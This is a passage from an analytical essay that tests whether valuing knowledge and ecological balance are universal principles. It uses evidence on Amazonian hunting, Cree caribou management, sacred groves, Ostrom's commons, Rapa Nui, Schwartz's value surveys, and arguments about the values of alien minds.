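| Meat for the whole village per day | 53 kg | 20.7 kg |

Shotguns let the Piro get their meat in much less time, but the Piro took hardly any more per person than the Machiguenga. Diamante, the Piro village, took more in total because more people lived there. Spider monkeys and howler monkeys had nearly disappeared around Diamante, while monkeys were much more common around Yomiwato, the Machiguenga village.

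Alvard concludes that the Machiguenga's hunting may be sustainable because the Machiguenga are so few, and that this doesn't show a commitment to conservation. His data support this, but they don't show that the Machiguenga lack one. The study measured how much meat they took, and people who cared deeply about monkeys might have taken the same amount.

### Taboos and respect for animals

The Piro do have a taboo on one threatened animal, the black caiman, a large relative of the alligator. Colding and Folke's *The Relations Among Threatened Species, Their Protection, and Taboos* includes it in a list of 70 taboos compiled from published studies. Each taboo forbids a whole community to use a particular species. About 30% of them cover species that the World Conservation Union listed as threatened.

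Colding and Folke don't claim that people avoid these species because they are threatened. A community may avoid an animal because it seems poisonous, appears in a creation myth or belongs to a god. The sample also wasn't random, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether 30% is more than we would expect by chance. A taboo can protect one species very well and leave others unprotected, as happened with the caiman and the spider monkeys.

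Berkes and colleagues give many examples of rules that look more like management. Cree hunters near James Bay in Canada try to rest each trapping area for several years so the beavers can recover. Herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, keep some pasture in reserve for droughts. On many of the Maluku Islands in Indonesia, an institution called *sasi* restricts when people may enter or harvest certain areas. Berkes and colleagues also describe a worldview, common in traditional societies, in which humans belong to a community of living beings and owe the others respect.

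This world view comes closer to valuing nature for its own sake than anything in the fishery models. But Berkes and colleagues don't claim that the people who follow these rules would explain them as an ecologist would. They add that biodiversity is often a consequence of a practice, not its aim.

Respect for animals can also lead people to kill more of them, depending on how they believe animals reproduce. Smith and Wishnie cite historical evidence that Algonquian hunters in northern Canada once thought game was inexhaustible. The hunters believed that animals returned to life if people ate them and treated their bones respectfully, and some thought it disrespectful to refuse an animal that offered itself. They therefore thought the way to have plenty of game was to kill as much as possible, with the proper rituals.

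Such beliefs can change. Berkes and Turner (2005) reply to Alvard and to Smith and Wishnie in *Knowledge, Learning and the Resilience of Social-Ecological Systems*, arguing that people have to learn conservation, often by depleting something first. Cree elders at Chisasibi, on James Bay, told of a great slaughter of caribou in the 1910s, soon after hunters acquired repeating rifles. The herd then disappeared from Cree hunting lands for about 70 years. When caribou came back in the 1980s, hunters again shot wildly, and few animals appeared the following winter. Two respected elders retold the story of the slaughter, and the next hunt was orderly, with little waste. By 1990 the caribou had reoccupied most of their former range along the coast.

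The elders' words clearly changed how people hunted, but it is less clear that the change in hunting is why the caribou stayed, because the herd was already spreading before anyone showed restraint. The story also combines moral and practical motives. The elders believed that hunters owed the caribou respect and that caribou leave people who don't show it, so a hunter who cared only about next year's meat also had reason to obey.

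### Forests that people protect

Sacred groves let researchers measure the effects of a belief. Berkes and colleagues report that a survey in Nigeria found 330 plant species in one sacred grove and only 23 in the unprotected land around it. The World Economic Forum (2018) described a more careful study in Epirus, in north-western Greece, which compared sacred groves with nearby control sites and found that the groves had a small but persistent advantage in biodiversity. The advantage was greatest for fungi, many of which grow in the dead wood and old trees that foresters usually remove.

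Larger reviews have reached different conclusions. *Conservation Biology Meets Religion* quotes a 2021 review that found positive effects across continents. *Sacred forest biodiversity conservation* combined 35 studies from 17 countries and found about as much biodiversity in sacred forests as in other forests nearby.

How much a sacred grove appears to protect depends partly on what researchers compare it with. If they compare it with farmland, the difference includes everything that clearing the land destroyed. If they compare it with another forest, they leave out land where people cut down the trees, so they may miss the main loss that a sacred grove prevents. Communities may also have chosen sites that were already rich in species or hard to farm.

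Even a large effect wouldn't show why people acted as they did. Smith and Wishnie describe a study of groves in the Philippines, where people left the trees standing to protect themselves and their children from spirits they believed caused disease.

Studies of Indigenous lands have similar problems. In 2019 Richard Schuster and colleagues compared more than 15,000 areas in Australia, Brazil and Canada and found at least as many vertebrate species on Indigenous-managed lands as in protected areas such as national parks. But they counted species using maps of where each one is thought to live, and these maps may include places where hunters have already eliminated it. Many Indigenous lands are also remote and thinly populated, which would help wildlife whatever the residents valued.

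In 2020, Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi used a stronger design, comparing forest just inside and just outside the borders of Indigenous territories in the Brazilian Amazon, before and after the government granted full property rights. Deforestation was lower inside the borders only where the residents had those rights. Legal title gave the residents more power to keep out loggers and ranchers but presumably didn't change their values. Values may still affect how people use that power, since some owners would sell the timber.

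### Shared pastures and paid guards

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage a shared resource by their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes successful cases that had lasted from about a hundred to more than a thousand years. The villagers of Törbel in the Swiss Alps, for example, share a high summer pasture. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows there than they can feed through the winter. Because each household can store only so much hay, the rule limits the total herd. An official fines people who break the rule and keeps half the money.

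Ostrom found that the lasting systems had several features in common. These were all social arrangements rather than beliefs about nature. The systems had clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions, and most of the people affected by the rules could help change them. Users watched one another or paid guards who answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated or serious offences, and there were cheap ways to settle disputes.

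The guards and fines are weaker evidence of self-interest than Smith and Wishnie claim. They argue that people who cared mainly about the common good wouldn't need them, but laws against murder don't show that most citizens place no value on life. Villagers who all loved their pasture might still want a guard, because one greedy neighbour could ruin it and because nobody wants to make sacrifices that others exploit. Ostrom emphasizes that people are more willing to follow a rule when they can see others following it.

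The content of the rules is better evidence. Some of Ostrom's oldest cases are irrigation systems around Valencia, Spain, where rules determine which farmer takes water and when. These rules protect farmers from each other but don't protect the river itself. Törbel's rule protects grass that cows can eat, on slopes where grazing helps keep the forest from returning.

We could separate the two motives by looking at what people do when a resource stops being useful. Ostrom also describes Japanese villages that for centuries guarded common land where they gathered firewood, fodder and grass for fertilizer. In the twentieth century, fossil fuels and factory-made fertilizer replaced much of what the land supplied, and many Japanese villages stopped looking after their commons. This suggests that they had cared for the land mostly out of prudence, though villages that were also losing their young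 people to the cities may still have felt affection for the land they neglected.

### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is the best-known example of a society that supposedly destroyed itself by ignoring ecological limits. Polynesian settlers found a small, remote island covered in palms. By the time Europeans arrived in 1722, the island was nearly treeless and had several hundred giant stone statues. In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that the islanders had cut down the palms to clear farmland, gather fuel, build canoes and move the statues. In his account, soil erosion, hunger and war followed, and a population of perhaps 15,000 or more crashed before any European saw the island.

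The economists James Brander and Scott Taylor published a model of such a collapse in 1998. It treats the forest and soil as one resource with stock $S$, which grows like the fish in a lake. The population $L$ harvests it without restriction, and grows when harvests are good:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right) - hLS, \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = L\,(\varphi h S - m).$$

Here $h$ measures how effectively each person harvests, $\varphi$ how much a harvest adds to population growth, and $m$ how fast the population would shrink with no harvest. In Brander and Taylor's main example, time is in decades and $r = 0.04$, $K = 12{,}000$, $h = 0.000004$, $\varphi = 4$ and $m = 0.1$.

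The population stops growing when the stock has fallen to $m/(\varphi h) = 6{,}250$, about half its original level. But by then there are too many people for the stock to hold steady, so it keeps falling and the population falls after it. Forty settlers who arrive in the year 400 become about 10,000 people by 1200 and fewer than 4,000 by 1722. The population eventually settles at about 4,800.

Brander and Taylor argue that most other Polynesian islands had no such crash because their palms grew faster. Rapa Nui's palm probably took 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, while common palms elsewhere took 7 to 10. If we raise the growth rate $r$ in their model from 4% to 35% a decade and change nothing else, the population rises smoothly and hardly overshoots. The people in both versions have the same desires and the same lack of rules, so in this model one society lasts without a crisis and the other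 doesn't only because their trees grow at different rates.

Later evidence casts doubt on the collapse itself. In 2006 the archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo used radiocarbon dates to argue that settlers arrived only around 1200, which is when the model's population reaches its peak. They also argued that rats that arrived with the settlers ate the palm nuts and helped prevent the forest from regrowing. In 2024 Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the rock gardens where islanders grew sweet potatoes among stones that protected the soil. The gardens covered less than one square kilometre, far less than earlier estimates, and could have supported only a few thousand people, about as many as early European visitors reported.

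Also in 2024, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues analysed the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. A severe population crash in the 1600s would have left later generations with unusually little genetic diversity. The researchers found no sign of such a crash and concluded that the population had grown steadily until the 1860s. Slave raiders from Peru then took many islanders away, and epidemics followed, leaving about 110 people by 1877.

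The genetic evidence counts strongly against a crash on Diamond's scale, though a smaller or slower decline might leave little trace. Nobody disputes that the forest disappeared, and if the later account is right, the islanders went on living there for centuries by changing how they farmed. That would be a counterexample to the claim that a society must keep its ecosystems stable to survive. But it would be weak evidence of what the islanders valued, because anyone who needed sweet potatoes had a reason to protect the soil.

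### What a single society can refute

Tikopia, another small Polynesian island, is a clearer case. Its first settlers cleared much of the forest, and at least six bird species disappeared. Smith and Wishnie report that the islanders eventually planted almost all the land with orchards and yams, and limited their own numbers through celibacy, contraception, abortion, infanticide and forced emigration. They deliberately kept their resource use sustainable for many centuries, but they were preserving an ecosystem they had made themselves.

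A single case like this is enough to refute the claim that every lasting society keeps its original ecosystem, but to refute the claim that every lasting society values ecological balance, we need one that lasted without valuing it. The Torres Strait islanders, who live between Australia and New Guinea, may be an example. Until recently there were fewer than 5,000 of them, surrounded by 30,000 square kilometres of shallow, productive sea. Berkes and Turner report no evidence that they had a traditional ethic of marine conservation. They could hardly have exhausted their waters, so they had little reason to develop one. This doesn't quite prove that they lacked the value, since an ethic can leave no evidence, and they may have valued balance on land.

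A defender of the universal claim could say that it applies only to societies powerful enough to ruin their environment. This would exclude the Torres Strait islanders at sea, but also many of the peoples cited as examples of living in balance. The claim could instead be restricted to industrial societies, but the oldest of these are only about 250 years old, and none has yet shown that it can last.

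Finding many lasting societies that valued ecological balance would not show that the value is necessary, or even that it helps. If 80 of 100 lasting societies held it, but so did 80 of 100 vanished ones, then it made no difference. We rarely know enough about what vanished societies valued to make this comparison. The lasting societies may also not be independent cases, because neighbours copy each other. Berkes and colleagues mention some 30 traditional fishing societies with similar systems of management, and take this as a sign that knowledge spread between them.

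Societies may also come to value ecological balance because they have lasted. Berkes and Turner argue that newcomers to a place often do great damage, and that people learn restraint over generations as they discover the place's limits. If so, we should expect old societies to value balance more often than young ones, even if many of the old ones survived their early mistakes by luck.

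## Whether the two principles are free of culture

Human societies treat their forests and fish very differently, but they may share some basic values. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) derives ten values from three requirements of human life: people's biological needs, coordination with each other, and the survival and welfare of groups. He considers them likely to be universal because they help humans cope with these requirements.

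### Ten values in 67 nations

The values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Each is a broad goal that people in all cultures recognize, though they disagree about how important it is. Curiosity belongs to self-direction, the goal of thinking and acting independently, which includes exploring. Schwartz traces self-direction to the organism's need for mastery and the need for independence in dealing with others. Concern for the environment belongs to universalism, the goal of understanding and protecting all people and nature.

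Schwartz also explains that people don't see a need to protect the environment until they notice that natural resources are scarce. They may then realize that failing to protect it will destroy what their lives depend on. On this account, concern for nature starts as prudence, and people who never run short of anything may never develop it.

Scarcity can also have the opposite effect. Schwartz reports that economic hardship leads people to value power and security more, and power in his scheme includes control over resources. So villagers who notice that the fish are running out may protect them, or may catch them before anyone else does.

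Samples from 67 nations support Schwartz's account of which values go together. He arranges the ten values in a circle, with similar motives close together. Universalism is next to self-direction and across the circle from power. In 18 countries, local researchers added survey items for values they thought the list had missed, but the answers revealed no further basic value.

People also agree surprisingly often about which values are most important. In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared average rankings among schoolteachers in 56 nations, students in 54, and more representative samples in 13. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated with the overall one at 0.8 or higher, where 1 would be a perfect match. The clearest exceptions were in several African countries, where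 people ranked conformity higher and self-direction lower.

These results are weaker evidence for knowledge and ecological balance than they may seem, because the rankings are of much broader values. The items that measure self-direction include freedom and creativity as well as curiosity, and those for universalism include equality and world peace as well as protecting the environment. Someone who cared a great deal about freedom and equality could rank both values near the top without caring much about knowledge or nature. Teachers and students have also spent longer than most people in schools, which tend to encourage curiosity.

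Being one of the ten values is also not enough to make something a value that everyone ought to hold. If it were, everyone ought to value control over people and resources, because power is one of the ten.

### Many nations, one species

Even perfect agreement among humans would reveal little about other intelligent beings. Someone who thinks that every intelligent being cares about nature would expect to find this concern in all 67 nations. So would someone who thinks that only humans care about it, because of their bodies and the way they live. Finding it there therefore supports neither view over the other. The nations are all samples of one species, and even as samples of human culture they are not fully independent, since people trade, migrate and read each other's books.

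Schwartz's derivation suggests that other beings might have different values. Two of his three requirements are about living with others. An intelligent creature that never needed company would not have to meet either, and might have no use for conformity or benevolence. It would still need some mastery of its surroundings, and Schwartz derives self-direction partly from that need. Curiosity is therefore more likely than most human values to appear in other beings, but the derivation supports it only as a means of coping.

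### What people would rather not know

Humans also largely agree about some things they don't want to know. In *Cassandra's Regret*, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero studied deliberate ignorance, which they define as choosing not to know the answer to a question of personal interest even when the answer is free. Interviewers visited 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to match each country's population by age, gender, region and size of settlement, and asked them all about the same ten situations. The table gives the German results.

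| Would you want to know... | Germans who said no |
|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% |
| what your partner will die of? | 90.4% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% |
| what you will die of? | 87.3% |
| whether your new marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% |
| the result of a football match you are watching on a recording? | 76.9% |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% |
| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% |
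| whether the expensive sapphire you bought abroad is genuine? | 48.6% |
| the sex of your child before birth? | 40.3% |

The Spanish results were similar overall but differed on some questions. For example, 69.2% of Spaniards didn't want to know about their Christmas presents, but only 34.7% didn't want to know the sex of an unborn child. Just 1.1% of Germans and 0.6% of Spaniards wanted to know the answer to every question.

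Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain these choices by anticipated regret. People imagine how they would feel if the news were bad, or if it spoiled a pleasant surprise, and choose the option that avoids the greatest regret. Much of this knowledge would be useful. For example, someone who knew when their partner would die could decide how much to save and how to spend their remaining time together. Nearly nine in ten Germans would decline to know this, so they presumably care more about something else.

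The sapphire question is different, because the test costs 50 euros and the buyer can't return the stone. A buyer who would keep and wear it whatever the result has no practical use for the test. Refusing the test isn't deliberate ignorance by the study's definition.

Almost everyone surveyed would rather not know the answer to at least one question. This refutes the claim that people always want to know whatever concerns them, but not Finnis's claim that knowledge is one good among several, since a person can think that knowledge is good and still prefer a few more years of peace of mind. We can't infer from the surveys how often people want to remain ignorant in general, because Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero deliberately left out questions where knowing the answer seemed to have only advantages, such as next week's winning lottery numbers.

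### Knowledge that custom restricts

Institutions also restrict knowledge. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero note that American courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury to make the verdict fairer. In a double-blind medical trial, neither doctors nor patients know who is receiving the drug, so that everyone can find out whether it works.

Some societies permanently restrict knowledge for religious reasons. In 1940 Pitjantjatjara men in central Australia told the anthropologist Charles Mountford about sacred places, objects and ceremonies that only initiated men were supposed to know. Mountford described them in *Nomads of the Australian Desert* in 1976. Members of the Pitjantjatjara Council asked the Supreme Court of the Northern Territory to stop the book's sale there, and the judge granted a temporary order. He accepted that the men had spoken to Mountford in confidence,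 and that the community could suffer serious harm if women, children and uninitiated men learned the secrets.

The Pitjantjatjara valued this knowledge enough to go to court over it, but they disagreed with Mountford's publisher about who should have it. Tough's ideal civilization stores what it knows so that anyone who comes later can find it, which would defeat the purpose of keeping this knowledge secret. Both sides could accept that knowledge is valuable and still disagree about whether to sell the book.

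The word "knowledge" also leaves open what kind of knowledge an agent should value. A navigator may be able to feel the direction of an island in the swell without being able to write down how, and a university that counts only what its scholars can publish and test might exclude this skill. Stich argued that even our standard for which beliefs are true is an accident of our history. But a principle can reflect local assumptions without anyone questioning truth itself, for instance by treating the knowledge found in libraries and laboratories as the norm.

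### Which state of nature to keep

"Ecological balance" has a harder problem, because many ecologists doubt that a balance of nature exists. The idea is ancient. Herodotus thought that divine wisdom had made timid animals prolific and fierce ones less so, and Linnaeus described an economy of nature in which God had arranged for species to keep each other's numbers in proportion. In 1930 the ecologist Charles Elton rejected the idea because wild animal numbers are always changing, usually irregularly.

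In *Discordant Harmonies* (1990), the ecologist Daniel Botkin describes a wood in New Jersey that nobody had cleared since 1701. Rutgers University acquired it in the 1950s to preserve an ancient forest of oak and hickory, and protected it from disturbance. But few young oaks grew, and maples began to take their place. Scars on old trees showed that before European settlement, fires had burned through the wood about once a decade, which helped the oaks. Keeping fire out was therefore changing the forest that the university wanted to preserve.

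Pollen in lake mud shows similar changes over a longer period. As the ice retreated from North America, different kinds of tree spread north at different speeds and by different routes. Some combinations of species that look permanent today have existed for only a few thousand years.

This criticism is strongest against the second reading of ecological balance, on which a society keeps its ecosystems in a stable state. The New Jersey wood could have been an oak forest with regular fires or a maple forest without them. Ecologists can predict the result of each policy, but choosing between them requires a preference, perhaps for the forest that the first European settlers saw. People whose ancestors lit the fires, or people who like maples, might choose differently.

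A defender can give up the idea of a fixed state and say that a society should keep changes within limits from which the ecosystem can recover. This is more realistic, since most ecologists accept that many ecosystems recover from fires and storms. But people still have to decide what counts as recovery. If a different kind of forest grows back with the same amount of timber, a sawmill owner may think the forest has recovered while a birdwatcher may not.

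The first reading, on which a society takes no more than nature renews, survives the criticism better. We can measure whether a catch exceeds the growth of a fish stock, however much the stock varies from year to year. But as the lake example showed, this reading doesn't determine how many fish to keep.

### A stock or a relative

Even calling fish a stock reflects a particular way of looking at them. In the fishery models, every tonne of fish is interchangeable with any other, and an owner can exchange fish for money or machines. Many people instead think of nature as family. The Māori of New Zealand's Whanganui River regard it as an ancestor, and have a saying that means "I am the river, and the river is me." In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognized the river, from the mountains to the sea, as a legal person. Two people speak on its behalf. The Crown nominates one, and the Māori tribes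 with interests in the river nominate the other.

The two views can lead to the same conduct. Someone who regards a river as an ancestor can still catch eels in it, and a careful owner may leave just as many eels behind. Smith and Wishnie's studies of conservation also give reason not to infer what people do from what they revere. The views differ when a substitute becomes available. If a factory could supply the same food and water more cheaply, the owner would have no reason to keep the river. Someone who regards it as an ancestor still would, just as people don't usually replace a grandmother when someone else can do what she does.

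Neither view follows from the idea of a lasting society alone. The principle that every civilization should manage its resources sustainably would assume the owner's view, while the principle that they should all honour rivers as their ancestors would make little sense to beings whose ancestors never lived near one. "Protect what you depend on" avoids both problems, but it doesn't determine what the Māori or the owner should do about the factory.

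### Whether aliens would think like us

Some principles might be universal if shared physical conditions made all intelligent beings think alike. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, gives two arguments that they would think alike. The first is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. To manage them, it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals, to break hard problems into easier ones, and to remember what worked.

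Minsky's second argument is that the simplest useful ideas have no close alternatives, so every developing mind will find the same ones. He and his student Daniel Bobrow ran the first few thousand of the simplest Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that follow a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. Most stopped, erased their data or got stuck in loops. All the machines that did anything interesting in effect counted, by adding one symbol to a string again and again. Minsky infers that a mind searching through simple processes will find our arithmetic long before any alternative.

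He also invites readers to leave out the number 4, so that they need another answer for 2 + 2. If they choose 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once they have made arithmetic consistent again, they have the old numbers with new names.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues in *Extraterrestrial Science* that aliens needn't have the same science as us, even though they would live in the same universe. He thinks science results from an interaction between nature and the beings who investigate it, so it depends on their bodies and culture as well as on nature. Everyone who asks the same question about nature may get the same answer, but aliens would ask different questions. He imagines intelligent porpoises with an advanced theory of how fluids move and no theory of crystals, and molelike creatures that never think of studying light. Colin McGinn's *Earth Philosophy* makes a similar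 point about a planet with no solid objects, but adds that this doesn't make scientific truth relative.

Intelligent beings might also have no science at all. Rescher roughly guesses that only about one in ten million planets with intelligent life has developed a science, though he stresses that his numbers are tentative. In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, Whiteson and Warner ask whether even technologically advanced aliens would want to understand the universe. In *Do aliens do physics?*, Whiteson (2026) suggests that technology might develop without theoretical understanding. The fishing village that improves its nets by copying the best ones shows how this could start.

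Minsky and Rescher disagree less than it seems. Minsky's argument is about the simplest tools of thought. He admits that it is weak, that it may apply only to early stages of mental development, and that it fails for complicated ideas, which can take many forms. So Rescher's porpoises could count fish and plan hunts as Minsky expects, and still study only currents.

In *Beyond Experience* (2001), the philosopher Norman Swartz challenges even the part about arithmetic. He argues that mathematics and physics are creative achievements, and that another species is about as likely to produce a Newton as a Beethoven. He points out that people took thousands of years to start treating zero as a number. This is good evidence that such ideas can arrive very late, but weaker evidence against Minsky's claim that minds eventually find arithmetic and all find the same one. The history of zero fits that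 claim fairly well, since the cultures that lacked zero didn't have a conflicting arithmetic in which two and two made five.

Aliens need not share our final values, however much their thinking resembles ours. According to Minsky's argument, every problem-solver has a reason to keep track of its materials and to learn what causes what. The sand-counter would do both, and it could use space and time extremely efficiently while covering a living planet with counting machines.

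### Values that everyone might come to share

In *Universal Values in the Light of System Science*, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport asks which values ought to be universal, whether people could agree on them, and what would happen if they didn't. He sets aside whether everyone already has certain values. He thinks people are more likely to agree on what is bad than on what is good, so he prefers Rabbi Hillel's version of the Golden Rule, which tells people not to do to others what they would hate to have done to them, over the version that tells them to do to others what they would like.

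Rapoport thinks universal agreement about what is true is possible, because science replaces the question of what we know with the question of how we know it. He thinks humanity probably needs this agreement to survive. He doesn't know whether people can agree about what is good, but believes our species won't last more than a few generations unless people agree at least about what is bad. He considers agreement about beauty unnecessary, since people can learn to enjoy each other's music and cooking without it.

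This supports a shared method more than a shared love of knowledge. Two people can agree on how to count the specks of dust on a desk while neither wants to know the number. Rapoport also points out that people can give away knowledge, unlike land, and still have it. That is true of a recipe, but sharing other knowledge can remove some of what makes it valuable to people. The Pitjantjatjara men would still have known their ceremonies after the book came out, but the ceremonies would no longer have been secret.

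Following Rapoport, we could restate the two principles as two bans, one on deceiving others about things they need to know and one on ruining what others live on. More people would probably accept these bans than a duty to build archives or honour rivers. But people in some places would resist the first ban. The anthropologist Fredrik Barth described how the Baktaman of New Guinea initiated men in seven stages, with elders misleading novices at one stage about things they would reveal at a later one. An elder might answer that this doesn't break the ban, because the novices don't yet need to know those things.

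### Thin principles and local ones

These examples suggest that a principle general enough to apply to every intelligent being gives little guidance, and that making it specific enough to guide them brings in local assumptions. The table sorts some versions of the two principles by how much they assume.

| Principle | Who it can apply to | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Act on accurate beliefs | Any agent that can be wrong about how to get what it wants | Carelessness about means |
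| Learn whatever is worth more to you than it costs | Agents that meet the conditions of Good's theorem | Depends on what they want |
| Preserve knowledge for whoever comes later | Agents that care about strangers | Burning archives, and perhaps taking secrets to the grave |
| Don't use up what you will need and can't replace | Agents with lasting needs | Depends on their needs and technology |
| Take no more than nature renews | Agents that use renewable resources | Overfishing, even for a profit |
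| Honour the river as your ancestor | People who have such a tie to a river | Replacing the river with a factory |

The dilemma is easy to prove for principles that rest only on what agents want. Suppose a valley can become a forest, a farm or a reservoir. Some possible agents have final values that rank the forest first, while others put the farm or the reservoir first. Each agent does best by choosing the option it ranks first, so such a principle cannot rule out any of the three for everyone. It can rule out only wasteful ways of reaching them, such as first digging the reservoir in the wrong place.

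We can get more guidance by assuming more about the agents. If they all need clean water, and the farm would poison the only supply, none of them should choose the farm. But the principle then no longer applies to beings that don't need clean water. Each such assumption rules out more options, but it also reduces the range of agents the principle applies to.

The proof covers only principles that rest on wants. Kant and Smith both hold that some requirements come from reason itself. If Smith is right that every agent has a reason not to interfere with others' ability to know and act, this reason counts against building a reservoir that would flood a village, however much the builders want it. The principle would then guide agents without assuming anything about their biology or culture.

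The dilemma returns, though, when we ask where Smith's picture of the ideal agent comes from. People who pass on knowledge in stages might describe an ideal agent as one who waits until it is ready to learn. Smith would answer that only his ideal follows from what agents are. His case therefore depends on that derivation, which faces serious objections.

### One principle in different places

The best reply to the dilemma is that a single principle can require different conduct in different circumstances. Smith's ban on harm, for example, forbids punching only creatures that fists can hurt, so the same ban applies differently to creatures with different bodies. Smith adds that radical disagreement about what morality requires doesn't show that there is no single answer, any more than disagreement about other questions does.

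This reply saves much of the argument. A principle like Gewirth's protects whatever other agents need in order to act, without mentioning Earth. It protects air and soil where humans live, but among beings that live on sunlight and minerals, it might forbid putting up a sunshade and permit cutting down every tree. Its guidance is definite in both places because the facts supply the detail it leaves out.

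The reply works only if the local material really consists of facts. A broken bone is an injury to a human by almost anyone's standards. The harm in Mountford's case is harder to judge. The initiated men would lose something that mattered greatly to them, while an uninitiated reader might gain something. To decide whether publication harms the community overall, we have to compare secrecy with openness, which is what the two sides disagreed about. Likewise, biologists can measure how quickly maples are replacing oaks, but not whether that damages the forest.

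A principle about harm can nevertheless take people's values into account without endorsing them. If a company pollutes the Whanganui, it harms those who regard the river as an ancestor in a way that it doesn't harm a tourist. Someone who thinks a river is only water can accept this fact about them as a reason for more care. But farmers who want to irrigate their crops from the river have values too, and a ban on harm doesn't determine how to weigh the two groups' values against each other.
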